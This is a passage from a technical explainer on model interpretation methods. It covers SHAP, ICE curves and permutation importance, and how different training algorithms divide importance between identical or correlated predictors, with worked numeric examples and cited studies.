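In real data, the two groups would rarely be exactly equal in size. With 52 patients in one group and 48 in the other, the partial dependence curve for the reversing model has a slope of (52 − 48)/100 = 0.04. An analyst who saw only that curve would conclude that dose hardly matters. But a nearly flat curve together with a permutation importance of 2 is a good reason to look at the individual curves, which show that the response differs between patients. Colouring those curves by each of the other predictors in turn would then identify g as the cause.

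### Signed values for single predictions

SHAP values have signs and belong to single predictions, so they supply some of what an importance score lacks. A SHAP dependence plot shows one predictor's SHAP values against the predictor's own values across many rows. With marginal filling-in, the plot for x reproduces the line, the U and the step exactly. In the reversing model, knowing x alone leaves the average prediction at 0, because g averages zero, and knowing g alone also leaves it at 0. The prediction moves to x·g only when both are known. Each predictor comes second in half of the orders, so each gets x·g/2. The plot for x is a cross, as it should be, but its arms have half the true slope because g gets the other half of the effect.

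With unequal groups, the direction can also be wrong. Suppose the model is f = x·h, where x averages 0 and h, independently of x, is 3 in four fifths of the rows and −1 in the rest. When h = −1, raising x by 1 lowers the prediction by 1. In such a row with x = 1, the prediction is −1. Learning x first moves the expected prediction from 0 to 2.2, because h averages 2.2. Learning x after h moves it from 0 to −1. The SHAP value of x is the average of 2.2 and −1, which is +0.6. For any x, it is 0.6x in this group and 2.6x in the larger group. Both branches of the plot therefore slope upwards, although the prediction falls with x in a fifth of the rows. Individual curves would reveal the problem because their slopes would be 3 and −1.

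*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of reversal in a model of heart disease. Among patients similar to a chosen one, the SHAP values for age rose with age, so a doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But when the researchers varied only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased. Changing age can also change the SHAP values of other predictors, such as chest pain during exercise, which the plot of SHAP values for age doesn't show.

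To warn doctors when the SHAP curve could mislead them, they vary age for each of the 50 most similar patients, record how the prediction changes, and draw the largest and smallest changes as an envelope around the curve. If the envelope is narrow, the curve is a fair guide to how the model responds to age in patients of this kind, but doctors should not read it that way if the envelope is wide. The envelope is computed from the same evaluations as ICE curves, so checking the SHAP curve here depends on a more direct method.

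*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that SHAP compares a prediction with a background distribution, while a person who wants a different decision needs to compare their present input with a changed one. Its method divides the difference between the two predictions among the predictors, taking into account the possible steps from one input to the other.

### A theorem about attributions

In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result about this problem. It applies to methods that give each predictor a share of a single prediction and that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some reference data. It is linear if adding models together adds their shares. When a model is a sum of separate one-predictor terms, each predictor's share then depends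 only on its own term. SHAP is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the row being explained.

The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, which neural networks easily satisfy. Roughly, a model in the class must be able to behave one way near the row and another way far from it, where some of the reference data lie.

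The reasoning is easiest to follow with a single predictor, because completeness then fixes its share at f(x) minus the average of f. Changing the model's predictions only away from the row shifts that average, and can give the share any value, without affecting how the model responds to small changes near the row. A model that is rising at the row and one that is falling there can therefore give the predictor exactly the same share.

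At x = −0.518, the linear and U-shaped models both predict −0.518, since (0.268 − 1)/1.414 = −0.518 for the U-shaped model. Both models average 0 over the data, so the SHAP value of x is also −0.518 in both. But a slight increase in x raises the linear model's prediction and lowers the U-shaped model's.

Suppose a rule takes the share as input and outputs "rising" or "falling", perhaps partly at random. Because the shares are equal, the rule outputs "rising" with the same probability p for both models. It is correct with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling one, and these add up to 1, the same total as for a coin toss. The theorem extends this to many predictors and to any rule based on a complete and linear attribution. In the worst case, the two rates of correct answers add up to no more than 1. The theorem applies to common uses of attributions, including detecting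 spurious predictors and advising a rejected applicant on what to change.

This result concerns the worst case, so SHAP values may still do better than chance for the models people actually train. It also doesn't cover narrower classes of models. If the model is known to be linear in x, for example, anyone who knows the average of x can calculate the slope from a nonzero SHAP value. The theorem doesn't limit what someone can learn by running the model, either. To find out whether the prediction rises with x near a row, they can increase x slightly and predict again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely first, and they found that repeated evaluations of the model could then outperform more complicated attribution methods.

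Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the functions in a class that give the observed prediction for a row, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions, as a collection, are less able to fit random noise than the collection they started with. By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but it is informative about shallow ones. A guarantee that the explanation stays nearly the same throughout a region around the row can also make it informative. They conclude that an explanation of a single prediction gives no tangible information about a model unless the provider also guarantees that the model is simple or the explanation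 is stable.

### The defence of SHAP

Defenders reply that SHAP values correctly measure something else. *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) describes a SHAP value as how far setting a predictor to its value in this row shifted the prediction from the average. At x = −0.518, that shift is −0.518 for both the linear and the U-shaped model, and it is correct for both. The online textbook chapter *Shapley Values* warns that a positive value does not mean that increasing the predictor would increase the prediction, and recommends pairing the values with ICE curves. It also stresses the choice of reference data. In its example of a model that predicts the sex of penguins, comparing one male with his own species instead of all penguins made body weight the main reason for the prediction.

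Some critics think the definition itself is at fault. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models in which the only predictor relevant to a prediction has a SHAP value of zero. This can happen with just two yes-or-no predictors, a and b. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and the model predicts 1 whenever a = 1. When a = 0, it predicts 4 if b = 0 and 0 if b = 1. The average prediction is 1.5.

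In the row with a = 1 and b = 1, the prediction is 1, and changing b makes no difference as long as a stays at 1. Yet a gets a score of 0 and b gets −0.5. Learning a first moves the expected prediction from 1.5 to 1, and learning a after b moves it from 0.5 to 1, so the two changes average to 0. Learning b first moves the expected prediction from 1.5 to 0.5, and learning b after a changes nothing, so the average is −0.5.

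*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the reply that SHAP simply measures something other than relevance, because no reading of such values seems safe for a human decision-maker. It also quotes an earlier justification of the method, that a predictor with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Whether this applies to b in the example depends on what "influence" means. Shapley's rule gives zero to a predictor that never contributes to any set, and b does contribute when a is unknown. But b could not have changed the result for this row, which is probably what a person reading it wants to know.

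Some critics don't blame Shapley's rule for such results. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes them entirely to how a set's worth is defined, and so looks for a better definition to use with the same rule.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare attribution methods with the p-value, which has an exact meaning but which scientists often misread as the probability that a hypothesis is true. They argue that attribution methods are in a worse position, because the methods all set out to find the important predictors but give very different answers. By contrast, the newsletter post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* reports that permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP usually gave a coherent picture of a model, though it admits that this evidence is anecdotal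 and that interactions make SHAP harder to interpret. The post successfully defends the arithmetic behind the scores, but the scores still don't show how the model would respond to a change, for which the post itself recommends ICE curves.

### Models that people can read directly

An additive model removes the need for most of these tools. It has the form

f = c + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fd(xd)

where c is a constant and each remaining term depends on a single predictor. Statisticians call a common version a generalized additive model, in which the terms can be smooth curves. Plotting the d curves displays the whole model. To find the effect of changing one predictor, a reader compares two points on its curve, and the answer is the same for every row.

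The separate tools also agree for an additive model. Setting predictor j to v in every row changes only its own term, so the ICE curves and their average are all parallel to fj. Marginal SHAP gives fj minus its average. Günther and colleagues (2026) point out that the converse also holds: if every SHAP value depends only on its own predictor, the model must be additive. They extend this to approximate cases. If, within some region, the SHAP values of each of the d predictors have a variance of at most ε at a given value of that predictor, then an additive model matches the original there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. For ten predictors and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01. A complicated model can therefore be readable for one kind of patient even if it isn't overall.

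An additive model also helps when the person explaining a decision has an interest in it. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) relays the argument that a company that refuses a loan has little motive to disclose the actual reason, and can choose among the reasons that different explanation methods produce. If the lender publishes the curves of an additive model, an applicant can work out the effect of each predictor without relying on the lender's choice of method.

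Additive models are this readable because they leave out interactions. The linear, U-shaped and step models are all additive, but the reversing model is not, and no additive model can approximate it. The average of x·g is 0 at every value of x and at every value of g, so the best additive model predicts 0 for everyone and misses the whole effect of the drug. Adding a term that depends on both x and g solves the problem, and a reader can plot it as two crossing lines. But 20 predictors have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. With all the pairs included, the effect of one predictor is spread over its own curve and 19 surfaces, which hardly anyone could add up by eye.

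Reading a model also shows only what that model does. Two analysts with the thermometer data could fit equally accurate models with different values of w. They would then publish different lines for x1 and x2, even though each line described its model exactly.

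## How training divides the signal between identical predictors

The thermometer data determine only the sum of the coefficients on x1 and x2, not w, the part that goes to x1. The division comes from something else, such as a penalty, the starting weights, the order of the columns or a random choice inside the software. (The arithmetic below assumes a sample so large that averages over its rows match those of the population.)

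### Least squares

Least squares chooses the coefficients b1, b2 and b3 that minimise the average squared error. At the minimum, the error multiplied by any predictor averages zero, which normally gives one equation per coefficient. Here the equation for x2 repeats the one for x1 because the columns are the same. The remaining equations give b3 = 1 and b1 + b2 = 2, which don't determine b1 and b2 separately. *The lasso problem and uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2013) points out that when columns depend on one another in this way, some predictor has a positive coefficient in one least-squares solution and a negative coefficient in another. In the thermometer data, b1 could be 50 or −48.

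Different software chooses different values of w. R's standard regression function keeps the copy that comes first and reports the other's coefficient as missing, so w = 2 and the permutation importances of x1, x2 and x3 are 8, 0 and 2. If x2 comes first in the file, they are 0, 8 and 2. The linear regression in scikit-learn returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is w = 1, so all three importances are 2.

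### Ridge and lasso

Many analysts add a penalty on large coefficients to the squared error, to stop a model from fitting noise. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, work out what each penalty does to identical predictors. Their Lemma 2 has two parts:

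- If the penalty is strictly convex, identical predictors receive identical coefficients, however small the penalty.
- Under the lasso, identical predictors never receive coefficients of opposite sign, and any other division of their total between them, with no change of sign, is an equally good solution.

A penalty is strictly convex if the midpoint of any two different sets of coefficients has a lower penalty than the average of their two penalties. The ridge penalty has this property. For example, the coefficients (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a penalty of 4, while their midpoint (1, 1) has a penalty of 2. The proof of the first part uses the same comparison. If a solution gave the copies different coefficients, replacing both with their average would leave every prediction unchanged and reduce the penalty, so the original could not have been the best solution. Ridge therefore gives w =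 1, apart from a slight shrinkage of the total.

This proof also needs a penalty that treats the two coefficients alike, and a change of units alone can break that condition. Suppose x1 is in degrees Celsius and x2 is the same reading in Fahrenheit, so that, after centring, x2 = 1.8·x1. The coefficients must now satisfy b1 + 1.8·b2 = 2, and their sum of squares is smallest when b1 = 0.47 and b2 = 0.85. With a very small ridge penalty, the permutation importances are about 0.45 for the Celsius column and 4.67 for the Fahrenheit column. The Fahrenheit column varies more, so it needs a smaller coefficient to have the same effect on the prediction. Scaling all columns to the same variance before training restores the equal division.

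With a penalty of 0.2 times the sum of the absolute coefficients, the lasso minimises (2 − b1 − b2)² + 0.2·(|b1| + |b2|). Any pair of non-negative coefficients with b1 + b2 = 1.9 achieves the minimum, so (1.9, 0), (0.95, 0.95) and (0.3, 1.6) have the same error and the same penalty. A pair such as (50, −48.1) predicts just as well but has a penalty about fifty times as large, so the lasso excludes the extreme solutions that least squares allows.

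Tibshirani proves that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many, and that all its solutions give the same predictions and have the same sum of absolute coefficients. Different solutions can still give nonzero coefficients to different predictors. In an example with five rows and ten predictors, one algorithm gave the fourth predictor a coefficient of 0.497 and another gave it 0. The solution is unique with probability one if the predictors come from a continuous distribution, but a duplicated column breaks that condition. For such cases, Tibshirani shows how to compute each predictor's lowest and highest coefficients across all solutions. In the thermometer data, the range is 0 to 1.9 for each copy, while x3 always has a coefficient of 0.9.

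The lasso can keep more than one predictor from a correlated group. For copies, Lemma 2 allows an even division as well as a one-sided one. When two predictors have a correlation of only 0.5 and their sum is the outcome, a lasso with a small penalty keeps both, because dropping either would greatly increase the error. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) therefore make too strong a claim in *The Attribution Impossibility* when they state that the lasso selects exactly one predictor from each correlated group and sets the others to zero.

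The claim does describe what common software tends to do with exact copies. The usual algorithm, coordinate descent, starts with all coefficients at zero and adjusts them one at a time. When it reaches x1, it raises b1 to 1.9. When it reaches x2, the remaining error is not quite large enough to justify the penalty on a second coefficient, so b2 stays at zero. The copy that the algorithm visits first therefore gets the whole coefficient. In scikit-learn that is normally the earlier column, but an option makes the algorithm visit the columns in random order, in which case the copy it visits first depends on the random seed.

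Zou and Hastie's elastic net combines the ridge and lasso penalties. The ridge part makes the combined penalty strictly convex, so identical predictors receive equal coefficients, and the lasso part can still remove useless predictors.

### Gradient descent

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The algorithm starts from random weights, computes how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In the thermometer data, the simplest such model is f = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3. The gradients of the average squared error for the two copies are

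gradient for w1 = 2 × average of (f − y)·x1

gradient for w2 = 2 × average of (f − y)·x2

These are equal, because x1 and x2 are equal in every row. Each step therefore adds the same amount to both weights, and the difference w1 − w2 stays at its starting value, which I will write as d. Training brings the sum to 2, so

final w1 = 1 + d/2

final w2 = 1 − d/2

Suppose that w1 starts at 0.8 and w2 at −0.4, so d = 1.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, which is the number that multiplies the gradient at each step, training proceeds as follows:

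| Step | w1 | w2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.12 | −0.08 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.11 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 0.23 | 1.65 | 1.20 |
| End | 1.60 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

The permutation importances are 2 × 1.6² = 5.12 for x1 and 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 for x2. Swapping the starting weights swaps the two scores. In both cases x3 has a score of 2, which falls between the scores of the two copies.

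These starting weights are rather far apart. By default, PyTorch, a common neural network library, draws the weights of a layer with three inputs from between −0.58 and 0.58. Two such weights differ by 0.38 on average, which would give scores of about 2.8 and 1.3. A smaller difference brings the scores closer together, but its sign still determines which copy ranks first, and each copy is equally likely to do so.

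*Theory of Deep Learning III* (Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2018) describes the general pattern for networks with more weights than they need. Near a minimum with zero training error, the weights can move in some directions without changing that error, and gradient descent does not correct them in those directions. In linear models, gradient descent from suitable starting weights, such as all zeros, leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is w = 1 for the thermometer data.

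They tested the idea on a five-layer network that classified small photographs. Once it made no errors on the training photographs, they repeatedly added random noise to all the weights and resumed training. Each time, the loss on the training photographs, which training minimises, returned to its earlier level, but the weights grew larger overall and the loss on the test photographs rose. In the thermometer data, the same treatment would shift w at random, but the test error would not rise because the copies agree in the test rows too.

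The conserved difference also appears in the first layer of deeper networks. Each hidden unit h first computes a weighted sum of the inputs,

ah = uh1·x1 + uh2·x2 + uh3·x3 + constant

and the rest of the network uses only ah. By the chain rule, the gradient for uh1 in one row is the gradient for ah times x1, and the gradient for uh2 is the same quantity times x2. So uh1 − uh2 keeps its starting value in every hidden unit, whatever the later layers look like and whatever kind of error the network minimises.

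The two weights have equal gradients on every row, so they also have equal gradients on any minibatch, the small random sample of rows that most training programs use for each step. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, sets each weight's step size based on that weight's past gradients. The two weights have had the same gradients throughout, so Adam gives them the same steps.

The importance scores of a deep network are harder to predict than its first-layer differences. If all the units are linear, the network's overall weight on x1 minus its overall weight on x2 is the sum over hidden units of (uh1 − uh2) times the unit's output weight. Training doesn't change the differences uh1 − uh2, but it does change the output weights, so even in this linear case the overall gap can grow, shrink or change sign. The gap still depends on the seed.

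### Weight decay and input dropout

Two common additions to training do push the copies towards equality. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, in addition to the gradient step. The gradient steps cancel in the difference, which leaves

difference after t steps = (1 − learning rate × decay)^t × starting difference

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.001, each step removes one ten-thousandth of the difference. After 10,000 steps the difference of 1.2 has shrunk to 0.44, and the two importances are about 3.0 and 1.2. After 50,000 steps the difference is below 0.01, and the result is nearly the same as ridge regression's.

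The formula also holds for AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay separately from the gradient. With PyTorch's default AdamW settings, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, 90% of the starting difference remains after 10,000 steps. Training a network with weight decay therefore doesn't guarantee that its copies end up equal.

Input dropout works faster. In each training row, it sets each input to zero independently with some probability p and divides the remaining inputs by 1 − p to keep each input's average unchanged. The two copies now have different values in many training rows, so their gradients differ. In effect, the network trains on simulated cable failures. Losing x1 adds w² to the squared error and losing x2 adds (2 − w)², so when both failures are equally common, the total is smallest at w = 1.

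For a linear model one can find the exact effect. Dropout multiplies each input by a random factor with average 1 and variance p/(1 − p). Since all the predictors in the example have variance 1, this adds

p/(1 − p) × (w1² + w2² + w3²)

to the average squared error, which is a ridge penalty. With p = 0.1, both copies end with a weight of about 0.95. With p = 0.5 they are also equal, but each is only 0.67, so the model underestimates the effect of the temperature. Dropout applied only to hidden units doesn't have this equalising effect. Whatever it does to a hidden unit, it does equally to that unit's weights on x1 and x2.

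### Ties in trees and forests

A tree has to choose one of the copies each time it splits on the temperature, instead of dividing a coefficient between them. A cut at x1 < 0.5 sends the same rows left as a cut at x2 < 0.5, so both improve the fit equally and the software needs a rule for ties. Scikit-learn examines the predictors in a random order at each node and keeps the first of the equally good splits, so the random seed determines which copy it uses. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, breaks exact ties by choosing the column with the lower index.

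When ties are broken at random, a small tree can easily favour one copy. If it splits on the temperature three times, the chance that all three splits use the same copy is one in four. The first split usually brings the largest improvement, so the random choice made there affects split-gain importance the most.

If two predictors are almost identical, one may give a slightly better split at every node, so the tree always uses that one. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, calls this masking. The other predictor never appears in the tree, although a tree grown without the first might use it prominently and predict nearly as well. The 1984 score for single trees accounted for this by also giving credit for surrogate splits, which are the splits on other predictors that most closely match each actual split. An exact copy of a predictor can match its splits perfectly, so both copies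 would get full credit. The current split-gain score credits only the predictor that the tree used.

The random choice of predictors at each split reduces masking in a forest, because x2 can replace x1 whenever x1 isn't available. The random samples of rows also make x1 look slightly better in some trees and x2 in others. Because the trees grow independently, their choices even out. If every tree in a forest splits first on the temperature and is equally likely to use either copy, x1's share of those splits will typically be within 5 percentage points of one half with 100 trees, and within 1.6 points with 1,000. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the ratio between the copies' importances approaches 1 in the same way, and that its deviation from 1 shrinks like one over the square root of the number of trees.

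Copies can score equally without each getting half of what the original would have scored alone. Louppe proves this kind of result for an idealised forest of infinitely many trees trained on unlimited data. At each node, a tree picks one of its unused predictors completely at random, and it keeps growing until it has used them all. The improvement at a split is the information gained about the outcome, in bits. The formula for a predictor's importance is then Shapley's average over orders again, with information in place of explained variance.

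Duplicating one predictor can lower its score and raise another's. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches, a and b, is up, and each switch is up half the time. Neither switch alone gives any information about the lamp, but together they give one bit. The bit goes to whichever comes second in the order, so a and b each score 1/2. If we add a copy of a, the three columns can come in six orders, and b completes the information in the four where it isn't first. Its score rises to 2/3, while a and its copy score 1/6 each, a third of a's old score, although the lamp and both switches are the same as before. With k columns for switch a in total, b scores k/(k + 1), and the columns for a share the remaining 1/(k + 1).

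If the outcome is a sum of independent parts, as in the thermometer data, a similar calculation with explained variance halves the duplicated predictor's score exactly, and x3 keeps its share. The lamp differs because its switches interact. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), a thesis that restates Louppe's results, likewise notes that a relevant predictor's score falls when a copy is added but is not simply halved. More copies amplify the effect.

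In a real forest, duplicating a column also changes the model. Suppose there are ten columns and the forest considers three at random at each node, so each column is available at 30% of the nodes. If we duplicate one column, at least one of the two copies is available at 49% of the nodes, while each other column is available at only 27%. The trees therefore have more chances to split on the duplicated signal, even though each copy may receive a lower score.

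### The predictor that boosting chooses first

Boosting fits each new tree to the residuals of the earlier ones, but exact copies still tie at every split on the temperature. If all the columns are available at every split, XGBoost's tie rule gives all these splits to x1. The split-gain importance, permutation importance and marginal SHAP value of x2 are then all zero. A new seed doesn't change this, but reversing the order of the columns does. If the program broke each tie at random, the two copies would share the splits about equally.

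In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue that when columns differ slightly, the one used in the first tree keeps an advantage. If two predictors A and B are correlated and the first tree uses A, fitting it removes some of the signal they share. According to the paper, A remains slightly more useful than B for predicting the residuals, so later trees choose it again, and over many trees the importance concentrates on A.

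They illustrate this with linear steps instead of trees and an outcome equal to A plus noise. Let η be the learning rate and ρ the correlation between A and B. After one step on A, the possible improvement from using A again is (1 − η)², and the improvement from using B is ρ²(1 − η)². The improvement from A is therefore larger by a factor of 1/ρ², which is 1.23 when ρ is 0.9.

But the factor was already 1/ρ² before the first step, when the improvements were 1 and ρ². A leads because the outcome consists of A and noise, and choosing it first has not increased that lead. If A and B contribute equally to the outcome, a step on A makes B slightly more useful for the next step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, one step on A reduces the covariance of the residuals with A to 90% of its old value and their covariance with B to 91%, so the next step uses B. The paper acknowledges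 that linear boosting alternates in this symmetric case. It attributes the lasting advantage to features of real trees, namely splits at thresholds, the dependence of lower splits on higher ones, and the random sampling of columns.

Thresholds could plausibly have this effect. A split at A = 0 leaves a jump in the residuals at exactly that value of A. Another split on A can be placed precisely around the jump, while a split on B is less precise because the jump is blurred along B. If B is an exact copy of A, the jump is equally sharp along both, so A has no advantage.

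Caraker and colleagues provide better evidence than the linear example. They simulated groups of five equally important predictors with a correlation of 0.9 and measured how much of a group's importance went to its top member. This share grew steadily as they added trees to a single boosted model, but stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the scores.

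A related comparison measured how uneven the scores were within each group, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. At a correlation of 0.9, this was 0.258 for a single model with about 15,000 trees, 0.232 for an ordinary tuned model, and 0.180 for an average over independent models. At zero correlation all three were between 0.163 and 0.170, so the gap seems to come from correlation. But the large model also predicted worse than the ordinary one, with a typical error of 0.733 against 0.613, and some of its extra unevenness may come from being a poorer model.

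### How large the advantage is

*The Attribution Impossibility* also gives a formula for the size of the advantage. It assumes that the predictor chosen first always competes with its full signal, while a correlated predictor has only the part that the first cannot account for, a fraction 1 − ρ² of its variance. If splits are proportional to these amounts, then

splits on the first predictor ÷ splits on the other = 1/(1 − ρ²)

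To test this, Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost models of 100 trees on 2,000 rows, with ten predictors in two correlated groups of five, using 30 seeds. Depth here is the largest number of splits a row can pass through in one tree.

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
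| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives a ratio four to eight times too high, partly because one split captures only part of a predictor's signal. A single split through the middle of a normally distributed predictor captures 2/π, or about 64%, of its variance. Replacing ρ² with αρ² and fitting α to the data for trees of depth 1 gave α = 0.60, close to that fraction. The corrected ratio is 2.18 at a correlation of 0.95, close to the measured 2.16, and it can never exceed 2.5.

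The correction works less well for deeper trees. At depth 3 the ratio hardly depends on the correlation, which the paper attributes to each tree spreading its several splits over different members of the group. At depth 10 the ratio is 2.23 even at a correlation of 0.3, so most of the imbalance there has little to do with correlation. The test also used a learning rate of 1, although the derivation assumes a small one. The paper describes its formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

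Even a moderate imbalance between the copies can change a ranking by permutation importance, because that score grows with the square of a predictor's contribution. If boosting divided the thermometer data's coefficient of 2 in a two-to-one ratio, the copies would contribute 1.33 and 0.67. Their importances would be 3.56 and 0.89, a ratio of four to one, and x3 would rank between them at 2. Split counts are only a rough guide to these contributions, since some splits improve the fit far more than others.

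### Dilution by many copies

A method that treats copies equally avoids an arbitrary winner, but it can make a strong signal look weak. Suppose that the temperature arrives in k identical columns instead of two, and that training divides its coefficient of 2 equally. Each copy then has a coefficient of 2/k, and its permutation importance is

2 × (2/k)² = 8/k²

A single column scores 8, four times as much as x3. Two copies score 2 each, level with x3, and three copies score 0.89 each, less than half of its score. An analyst who kept only the top predictor would then choose x3 and discard the temperature, although it is the stronger signal. Scores that are not based on squared coefficients fall more slowly:

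| Columns for the temperature | Permutation importance of each | Shapley share of explained variance | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| x3, for comparison | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |

The values in the SHAP column are calculated for normal distributions, as before, and apply to both marginal and conditional SHAP. Each copy still ranks above x3 by Shapley share of explained variance with three copies, and falls below it only with five.

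Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derived a more general formula. They consider k normally distributed predictors with variance 1, the same correlation c with one another and the same covariance τ with the outcome. When the model is the best possible one, the permutation importance of each is

2 × (τ/(1 − c + k·c))²

In the thermometer data τ is 2, and as c approaches 1 the formula approaches 8/k². With three predictors and c = 0.9 it gives 1.02, so near-copies are diluted almost as much as exact ones. The formula doesn't strictly apply at c = 1, because least squares then has no unique solution. The equal division comes from the assumption that all the predictors have the same covariance with the outcome.

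The average scores followed the formula in forests of 1,000 trees, with τ = 0.7, c = 0.5 and between 2 and 62 correlated predictors. As the number of correlated predictors increases over that range, the predicted score falls from 0.44 to about 0.001.

Dilution also affects which predictors an analyst keeps. In another simulation by Gregorutti and colleagues, two predictors had a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and four independent predictors had a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives each of the correlated pair a score of 0.27 and each of the other four a score of 0.72. If one of the pair is removed, the other scores 0.98 and ranks first. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend removing the lowest-ranked predictor, then retraining the model and recomputing all the scores before removing another.

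How much a forest dilutes the score depends on how the program computes it. Suppose each tree uses only one of the k copies. Shuffling a copy raises the error by 8 in the trees that use it and leaves the others unchanged. Breiman's original method averages these increases over all the trees, which gives 8/k. Measuring the error of the forest's combined prediction gives 8/k², because averaging in the other trees' predictions shrinks the mistake before the program squares it. Real trees can also use several copies, and a wrong value in any of them may send a row to the wrong branch. This may be why the two copies of longitude in the New York rent data each kept about half of the original score instead of a quarter.

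The blog post *Feature Correlation and Feature Importance Bias with Random Forests* uses simulated data with 1, 5, 10 or 25 copies of the outcome as predictors, along with five irrelevant predictors. Each copy predicts the outcome perfectly, but the forest's importance score for each copy fell as the number of copies increased.

With gradient descent, the starting weights can outweigh the dilution. All k copies receive the same steps, so each ends at

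2/k + its own starting weight − the average starting weight of the copies

The shared part, 2/k, shrinks as the number of copies grows, but the starting weights do not necessarily shrink. If three copies start with weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, they end at 1.17, 0.67 and 0.17, with importances of 2.72, 0.89 and 0.06. One copy of the temperature then ranks above x3 and the other two rank below it. With a different seed, another copy may rank highest.

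## Predictors that are correlated but not identical

Exact copies are rare. More often, two predictors are correlated but not equal, like the living area of a house and its number of rooms. If enough rows depart from the usual relationship between the two, a linear regression can estimate a separate coefficient for each, and credit is divided less arbitrarily than it is between copies. But shuffling can overstate the importance of correlated predictors, and the scores that statisticians recommend instead can err the other way and give them almost none.

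### Rows that never occur

Suppose x1 and x2 have standard normal distributions and a correlation of 0.9. Their difference has variance 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, or a standard deviation of about 0.45. They differ by more than 1.34, or three standard deviations, in fewer than 3 rows in 1,000. Shuffling x1 makes it independent of x2, which raises the variance of the difference to 2, and 34% of the rows then have a gap that large. The training data contained almost no such rows, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations. In an example from Hooker and Mentch, the data record both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

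A linear regression extends the same plane everywhere, so if the true relation is linear, its predictions are good even for impossible rows. Forests behave differently. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 rows in which x1 and x2 ranged from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was x1 plus a little noise, and x2 had no effect. One row is enough to follow what happens when x2 is shuffled:

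1. The row has x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.9, and the forest predicts about 0.9.
2. Shuffling changes x2 to 0.1. The right prediction is still 0.9.
3. No training row lies near this combination, but each tree still has to send the row to a leaf, a final group of training rows whose average outcome serves as the prediction. The leaves that cover this empty corner take their training rows either from the region where both predictors are high or from the region where both are low.
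4. Some trees therefore predict about 0.9 and others about 0.1. If half do each, the forest predicts 0.5, and the squared error for this row rises from nearly 0 to 0.16.

The trees split on x2 only because it can substitute for x1 at nodes where x1 isn't available. The positive score for x2 is a fair description of this forest, but it comes mainly from combinations of predictor values that no real row will have.

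Neural networks extrapolate badly in another way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on data of the same kind and found that their predictions differed much more away from the data than near it. This variation increases the squared error on the shuffled rows, and so the importance score. Partial dependence and ICE curves have the same weakness, since they also set one predictor to values that don't fit the others. In this experiment, the individual curves followed the true relation where there were data but could be far from it elsewhere.

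### Ten predictors with known coefficients

To measure the effect on a ranking, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome with a known formula:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

All ten predictors were uniform between 0 and 1, only x1 and x2 were correlated, and the noise was small. Because x1 to x5 have the same coefficient and the same variance, shuffling each column in turn and predicting with the true formula would give them the same score at any correlation. The simulation therefore isolates how using a fitted model instead of the true formula changes the scores.

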